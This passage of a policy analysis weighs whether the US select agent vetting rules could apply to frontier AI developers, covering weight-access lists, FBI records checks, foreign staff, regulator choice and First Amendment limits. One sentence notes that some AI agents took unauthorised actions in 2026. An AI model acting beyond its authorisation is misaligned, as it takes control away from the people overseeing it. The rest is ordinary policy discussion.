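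New York therefore has a register even though the federal government does not. Congress could still override some of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. If Congress took that approach but kept federal safeguards voluntary, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

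On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law that would set minimum standards and let states impose stricter ones. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test the most advanced models, and developers would assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. The authorities could block training or use, regardless of the user's nationality, if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safety and security.

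Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that OpenAI's chief executive called for tighter rules on the same day. Both leaders pointed out that their companies had voluntarily paused the testing or release of models that fell short of safety standards. Large developers can probably afford compulsory tests more easily than small competitors, so their support doesn't mean the tests would be cheap.

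### Why the select agent law does not cover AI

The federal government could not add AI models to the select agent programme under the 2002 Act, which lets HHS and USDA regulate biological agents and toxins, because model weights are neither. The FBI's check applies only to people who want access to listed agents, so an AI company's staff would not need it just because the company's model could explain how to grow anthrax.

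LawAI considered whether HHS could get around this with a broad reading of the Act. One provision, 42 U.S.C. 262a(b), requires HHS to set up security measures that prevent people from getting listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. HHS could in theory argue that controls on a model that helps people make listed agents are such a measure, because making an agent is a way of getting one.

A legal scholar had already made a similar argument that HHS could use this provision to make gene synthesis companies check their orders for dangerous sequences. The HHS preparedness office also seemed to think the programme gave it some authority over new synthetic pathogens.

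The argument is weaker for AI developers than for DNA companies, which send customers physical material that could become part of a pathogen. An AI developer supplies information, and the customer still has to obtain the material and do the laboratory work. The provision also offers no way to regulate a model whose only hazardous capability is cyberattack.

LawAI concluded that HHS was unlikely to try, because the department interpreted its powers narrowly and lacked the staff and expertise to oversee general-purpose models, although it might manage a scheme for specialised models used in drug discovery or gene editing. If HHS did try, courts would probably rule that it had exceeded the authority Congress gave it.

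The memo discussed existing powers in order of likely usefulness, with export controls near the top and the select agent programme last. LawAI expected export controls to be used in new ways for AI oversight in the near future, and mentioned is-informed letters, the tool that Lutnick used in 2026. The memo also concluded that a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

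### RAND's proposals for a regulator

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, describes four ways such legislation might improve security at AI developers. It draws on a study of seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It rates each approach for the protection it would give and for how well it would limit the burden on industry.

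| Approach | Who would run it | How it would check developers | Security | Limits burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, inspections and attempted break-ins by government testers | High | Low |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | The General Services Administration, under White House budget office policy | Outside assessors and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium | Medium |
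| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Outside assessors and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | The companies, with government help | No formal system | Low | High |

These ratings are the team's judgement, since nobody has tried the approaches on frontier developers. The reasoning is that a regulator with legal powers can set strict standards for every high-risk developer, while a voluntary scheme has to stay lenient enough that companies will join.

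The compulsory approach would need an Act of Congress to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and the institute would assign the model a risk tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for the institute to review. Approval and inspection would follow, then audits and quarterly risk reports.

CDC and USDA already regulate laboratories in much the same way. The institute's sanctions would also be similar, including corrective action plans, increasing penalties and suspension of operations. It could publicly name companies that broke the rules.

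RAND's institute would test security more directly by having government testers try to break into a developer's systems, which could reveal weaknesses that an inspector with a checklist would miss. The standards would also aim to protect developers against foreign governments, whose hackers may have far more money and skill than ordinary thieves.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could give AI developers more access to its personnel vetting programmes. A developer could then learn things about an applicant that an ordinary employer cannot. They include this among the voluntary measures, along with shared intelligence and more access to government break-in tests. A company could therefore decline to have its staff vetted, whereas a laboratory that wants select agents must submit the name of everyone who will have access.

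## Whether the same split would suit AI developers

At least two works on AI policy use the Select Agent Program as a precedent. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites it as an example of a national register that the government backs with inspections and background checks. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) interviewed three former CDC officials for *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They concluded that the programme is in some respects a good precedent for licensing AI. Most licensing schemes begin when a company wants to sell something, but a laboratory needs approval before it does any research with a select agent. AI may need the same treatment, because thieves can steal a dangerous model while its developer is still training it.

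The study's main evidence that registration works is that the programme suspended or revoked ten of roughly 300 registrations. This shows that inspectors found serious faults and acted on them, but not that they prevented an attack. The study draws lessons for AI about licensing, inspectors and lists, but none about background checks. Any judgement on splitting the work between a technical agency and the FBI is therefore mostly inferred from the pathogen programme.

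### What the government would list

An inspector who finds a vial labelled *Yersinia pestis* can look the name up, but an AI model's name doesn't show what the model can do. Someone has to test it, and the result depends on the questions, the tools the model can use and how long it has to work on each problem.

Lawmakers have looked for a simpler measure, usually the amount of computation used in training. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training computation is a poor proxy for capability. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet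 almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better when they have more time to reason, so the computation used in training does not fully determine how capable they are.

Biologists have had similar trouble. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the National Research Council found in 2010 that it would be many decades before regulators could predict a pathogen's dangerous traits from its genome with enough certainty. It suggested putting a "yellow flag" on genetic sequences that might contribute to a new threat. An AI regulator could similarly record the training methods and early behaviour of models that turned out to be hazardous, and take more care with new models that share them.

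Anderson-Samways and Acharya would also keep some tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a published one. But then a company could not tell in advance whether a rule applied to it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. For vetting staff, this would work better than a list of models, because an engineer may work on several models, and a model's weights need protection before testing is finished. A spending threshold would miss a small company with a specialised but dangerous model, such as one for designing toxins. A regulator could use both methods, requiring companies to register based on their spending and testing their models to decide which need stricter protection, as Tier 1 pathogens do.

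The rules on restricted experiments may also be worth copying. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests from laboratories that thought an experiment might need permission. It found that 20 did, and refused eight of them. An AI regulator could require permission for a few kinds of training, such as deliberately teaching a model to modify viruses, and not restrict the rest of a developer's research.

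### What counts as access

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and revoking the thief's approval would not get the copy back. But weights are easier to guard than microbes in one respect, because a computer can record who opened a file and how much data left the network, while a scientist can take a drop from a tube without leaving a record.

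With AI, people can have several kinds of access, and only some of them resemble holding the key to a freezer of select agents.

| What the person can do | Closest equivalent in a laboratory | Could the FBI check each person? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Opening the freezer | Yes, if the developer keeps the group small |
| Use an unreleased model without its safeguards | Handling a live agent | Yes, including outside testers |
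| Read training methods and research plans | Knowing how to grow an agent, which the rules do not cover | Possibly, but this may include most technical staff |
| Use a released model over the internet | None | No, there are far too many users |
| Download weights that a developer has published | Collecting a pathogen from nature | No |

More people may be able to copy the weights than the developer thinks. They include anyone who runs the servers that hold the weights, and probably anyone who can change the software on those servers without a second person's approval. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anybody there with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said the company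 had moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work in August 2026.

A rule like the one for select agents would give developers a reason to shorten their access lists, since each person they removed would be one fewer to vet. Shortening the lists could do more good than the vetting itself.

The same split would do nothing to prevent misuse by the public. A model that helps a user grow anthrax is dangerous even if nobody steals its weights, so the developer also needs safeguards in the product and checks on suspicious accounts. The select agent programme never faced this problem because people need physical access to anthrax to use it.

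### Which agency has the expertise

CDC's own work with pathogens gave it both its expertise and its conflict of interest as a regulator. No civilian agency trains frontier models, so an AI regulator would have less of that conflict but would also know less about the technology.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, compared possible regulators. The Commerce Department tests models and has experience with export controls on advanced chips. The Energy Department has supercomputers, scientists at its national laboratories, and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith found that no option fit well, because machine learning expertise was concentrated in companies and universities. He thought speed might be the most important quality in a regulator. HHS and USDA are required to review the select agent list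 only every two years, and an AI regulator's list would be badly out of date by then.

Commerce has since gained experience through CAISI, its testing centre, so it is the closest counterpart to CDC in 2002. But CDC already had a list, a register and a safety manual when Congress expanded its role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI test models before release. The proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would hardly constrain anyone. The institute also thought that government testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

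In 2017 CDC and USDA had 62 inspector positions for a little under 300 laboratories. An AI regulator might need no more than that for all the frontier developers, which should make staffing easier, but each specialist would be harder to hire. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cited the pathogen inspectors as proof that the government can recruit competent people for technical work, but doubted that it could match AI salaries. LawAI pointed out in 2024 that the Defense Production Act let agencies hire outside the normal civil service and pay more, which would reduce the pay gap but not eliminate it.

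### What a records check would find

Jay Clayton, head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The FBI's select agent check was not designed for that threat. Its nationality rule covers only nationals of countries that the State Department lists as supporting terrorism, and the list does not include China, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

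Suspicion that an applicant is an agent of a foreign power is one category that does fit AI developers, but in those cases the health agency decides whether to refuse access. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, a technical agency with little background in espionage would have to make the most important decisions about people, perhaps without seeing the evidence. This weakness affects a few cases involving pathogens but would be central to screening people for AI work.

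Two recent cases suggest who would pass a similar check at an AI developer. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that, according to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find colleagues likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. He has pleaded not guilty. He is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the nationality rule would not have applied to him even if Saudi Arabia were on the list. These accounts mention no earlier conviction.

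In the other case, also described in Mint's *AI national security threat*, a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Neither case was about copying a model's weights, so a rule that covered only people with access to the weights might not have applied to either man.

The check would still be worthwhile, because the FBI's classified files are probably more useful against foreign agents than against a disturbed scientist with no record. It would not stop hackers who break in from abroad. No check of staff would prevent AI agents from taking unauthorised actions, as some did in 2026.

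Employers are better placed to notice recruitment as it happens. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that AI companies are hiring former intelligence officers for $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who works for the security consultancy Control Risks, helps executives recognise when a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop could be an attempt to befriend or blackmail them. An AI developer would need to ask about this kind of contact in its suitability assessments, whereas a pathogen laboratory mainly looks for unstable or unsafe behaviour.

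### Foreign staff

There seems to be no public figure for the share of foreign nationals on a frontier developer's staff. The nearest figures measure other things:

- Hu, writing in the South China Morning Post about an older Georgetown University study, reported that 59% of employed computer scientists with PhDs in the United States came from abroad. Many of them may since have become citizens.
- Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of 42 leading American AI start-ups, or 60%, had at least one immigrant founder.
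- All 11 researchers whom Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

The figures make it very likely that a rule against foreigners would remove people whom a developer could not easily replace. However, people born abroad may be citizens, and a few star researchers are not representative of a whole company.

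The select agent rules are milder than the Commerce Department's licence requirement of June 2026, which covered every foreign employee of Anthropic. Under the select agent rules, a Dutch or Chinese researcher with a valid visa and a clean record passes. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to The Information, as cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article argues for published, risk-based criteria instead, and individual FBI checks could be part of that approach.

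Chinese researchers have reason to worry about how officials would use such a check. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. It also notes that many high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. With a discretionary category based on suspicion, officials could repeat these mistakes out of public view. Researchers who leave also have better alternatives than they once did, because Chinese companies now train advanced models.

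Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still doing research there in 2025, according to a New York Times article reposted by Low (2025). Those 87 stayed through several years of suspicion and travel restrictions, so a fair and predictable check would probably drive few of them away, though a slow or arbitrary one might drive away more.

### A developer with 3,000 staff

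Suppose Congress applies the select agent rules to a hypothetical AI developer with 3,000 employees, 200 of whom have access to the weights of its best models. Of those 200 people, 110 are US citizens, 40 are permanent residents and 50 have work visas.

The company registers with the technical agency and appoints a Responsible Official. It lists its most capable models, the data centres that hold them, and the 200 people who can copy the weights. Inspectors then check whether the list of people is correct. If they find that a team of contractors can also copy the weights, the company must either vet the contractors or remove their access.

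The FBI checks the 200, who make up about 7% of the staff. If they failed at the same rate as pathogen workers, 0.56% per check, about one of them would fail. If the law covered all 3,000 employees, about 17 would fail. Both numbers could be higher, because scientists who expect to fail rarely apply to work with select agents, while these engineers already have their jobs. Finally, the company does its own suitability assessments. At $2,000 each, these would cost about as much as employing one or two of the former intelligence officers that AI firms are hiring.

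Here is what would happen to eight invented people.

| Person | Among the 200? | FBI check | Employer's assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a 20-year-old fraud conviction and a good record since | Yes | Fails | Irrelevant | Barred |
| Engineer who admits using marijuana last month where state law allows it | Yes | Fails | Irrelevant | Barred |
| Iranian researcher on a work visa | Yes | Fails | Irrelevant | Barred |
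| Iranian researcher with permanent residence | Yes | Passes | Finds no concern | Admitted |
| Chinese researcher on a work visa with no record | Yes | Passes | Asks about contacts and finds no concern | Admitted |
| US citizen in debt whom a foreign agent is trying to recruit | Yes | Passes | May find it, if someone asks or a colleague speaks up | Uncertain |
| Manager who sells research plans to a rival government | No | None | None | Missed |
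| Hacker working for a foreign government | No | None | None | Missed |

The three people whom the law bars may all be harmless, and the three who pose a real threat all pass the FBI's check. The table understates the check's value because it leaves out spies and criminals who would not apply for a job that required fingerprints, and nobody can count them.

Congress could avoid some needless exclusions by dropping the marijuana rule, limiting how long a conviction counts and letting the agency make exceptions. None of these changes would weaken protection against spies.

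The FBI could handle the work if the law covered only a small share of developers' staff. Five developers of this size would have 1,000 people to check every three years, or about 333 a year, which would add about 8% to the roughly 4,200 checks the FBI completes now. Covering all their staff would add 5,000 checks a year and more than double the workload.

### A civilian agency or a security agency in charge

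The best argument for a civilian lead is that it limits what each part of the government can do. Technical staff would judge models and security measures against published standards. The FBI would answer a short list of questions about particular people, who could appeal. Engineers would have less reason to fear that a routine inspection was really an investigation, so they might be more willing to report mistakes. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which advocates compulsory vetting of frontier models, argues that a system without predictability and equal treatment will fail, and that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models reach the market. A law with fixed criteria protects against politicised decisions better than a letter from a cabinet secretary does.

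Those who want a security agency in charge can reply that, for AI, the security agency is the one with the technical expertise. Containing Ebola takes knowledge of ventilation, protective suits and disease, but containing model weights is a matter of computer security, which the NSA knows more about than any civilian agency does. The NSA also knows what foreign intelligence services are trying to steal. On this view, one agency should handle both the technical and the security work, and the people with access should have full clearances.

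Some politicians think even that is not enough. Eleven senators wrote to the Energy Secretary in January 2026 to demand a ban on Chinese citizens in the national laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. They argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that Beijing can threaten people overseas. An honest researcher could therefore become a spy after passing every check. This concern about coercion is serious, and a records check cannot address it. But a ban would exclude the great majority who never spy, and it would not stop spies recruited from other nationalities, including Americans. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work in those laboratories in the 2024 financial year, so the Energy Department evidently thought it could manage the risk case by case.

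Deeper vetting also requires more staff. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had two overseers for 27,000 research awards and now plans to screen academics with software. David Cattler, who ran the agency that conducts background investigations for security clearances, said such tools should support human analysts, who can assess context and intent. A security agency that relied on software to choose whom to bar could easily mistake ordinary collaboration for espionage.

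The NSA might also want to use the models it regulates, since its own work involves breaking into foreign networks. That would give it a conflict of interest at least as awkward as CDC's. As a workable compromise, the NSA could advise on protecting weights and warn developers about particular threats, while a civilian agency made the decisions.

### The case against any licensing

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a power to approve models soon becomes a power to punish companies. He expects large firms to capture the regulator and politicians to use the regulator against firms they dislike. He thinks the danger is greater for AI than for drugs because people use AI to express themselves.

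Events in 2026 gave him some evidence. The government never published a standard that Anthropic's models had failed, and the company had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of politics, also thought the episode contradicted the government's promise of a voluntary system. It noted that two weeks later OpenAI previewed its next model and included a statement about its engagement with the government.

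The same objection applies to vetting staff. If officials can reject individual engineers on secret grounds, they can cripple a project without taking action against the company. A developer that depends on five researchers would hesitate to criticise the agency that approves them.

However, Londoño considers the informal system worse in some ways than an open licensing regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which at least has to give technical reasons and allow challenges. He wants Congress to set clear parameters that apply only to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. The select agent law partly meets that demand, since it sets out the grounds for refusal and lets people appeal. It falls short when a refusal is based on suspicion, because the evidence may stay secret. His argument is strongest against discretion, so it applies more to these refusals than to a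 simple ban on people with felony convictions.

An opponent of all licensing could add that compulsory vetting protects only the companies that obey American law. If a foreign competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, guarding the American one achieves little. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the American model is, and it supports reviewing the rule regularly more than it supports having no rule.

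### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, which can include software. In the leading example, *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a programmer challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption software. A district court agreed that his source code was protected. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code from object code, which instructs a machine and communicates nothing to people. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind future courts.

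Mark and Scher (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but probably does not protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody reads. Opponents of regulation would reply that a language model's function *is* expression, so a court could not separate function from expression as it might separate a building's lift shafts from its decoration.

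Mark and Scher expect that even a court that accepted that reply would let the government license the release of models, as long as the procedure had adequate safeguards. They consider secrecy rules for AI research much harder to defend. Courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

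The paper is about releasing models and publishing research, but its distinction is also useful for vetting staff. A rule about who can copy a file of weights is further from speech than a rule about which models a company may release, so it should be easier to defend. A government rule covering everything a spy might want would be harder to defend. The Google engineer stole documents, and requiring a licence to read or discuss the ideas in such documents would face the strongest constitutional objections. Companies can protect much of this information themselves through contracts and trade secret law, since the First Amendment restrains only the government.

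Mark and Scher also advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that companies know when they can claim a fair hearing. A law that barred individual engineers would need to define the same things for them.

### Four ways to vet the staff

The table compares four designs, using the invented developer's 200 people.

| Design | Who would do the vetting | What it would detect | Main weakness | Effect on the 90 non-citizens |
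|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records check only | The FBI | Criminal records, false identities, existing suspicion | Misses a spy with a clean record | Excludes few |
| Records check and employer assessment | The FBI and the developer | The same, plus some changes in behaviour and contacts | Depends on how honestly the developer looks | Excludes few, unless the developer is overcautious |
| Full clearances | Government investigators | Debts, foreign contacts and personal history | Slow and expensive | Normally excludes all of them |
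| Voluntary vetting | The government, at the developer's request | Whatever the developer asks about and the law allows | The least careful developer can decline | Depends on the developer |

A records check alone is the easiest option to write into law and the hardest to abuse, if Congress removes the less relevant categories. But it would bring little benefit for the effort of passing a new law, because it is weakest against the people most likely to steal a model.

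Adding an employer's assessment addresses more of the threat at modest cost. Universities designed their own Tier 1 assessments with almost no minimum standard, and Congress should not repeat that. It could require developers to ask employees about foreign contacts and serious debts, to watch for unusual copying, and to prevent any one person from moving a full set of weights alone. The last two would also help if a hacker took over an honest employee's account. Developers would still have reasons to overlook problems in a star researcher, so inspectors would need to review some actual decisions as well as the written procedure.

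Requiring full clearances would reveal the most about each person. But clearances are normally open only to US citizens, so the invented company could not use 90 of its 200 people (45%) for this work. The rest might wait up to two years if they needed the most thorough investigation. Full clearances could still be worthwhile for a handful of people who handle classified test results or the keys to the most dangerous model. For everyone else, the company would probably lose more in skill and speed than it gained in security.

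Voluntary vetting could start soon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, described by Homeland Security News Wire, already lists help with vetting staff among the ways security agencies can support AI companies, and Mitch and colleagues proposed something similar. Voluntary vetting would not cover a developer that refuses, but it could provide evidence that is missing from the pathogen figures. If two or three companies volunteered the names of everyone who can copy their weights, and the government published how many checks raised a concern and of what kind, Congress would be much better informed when deciding whether to make the check compulsory.
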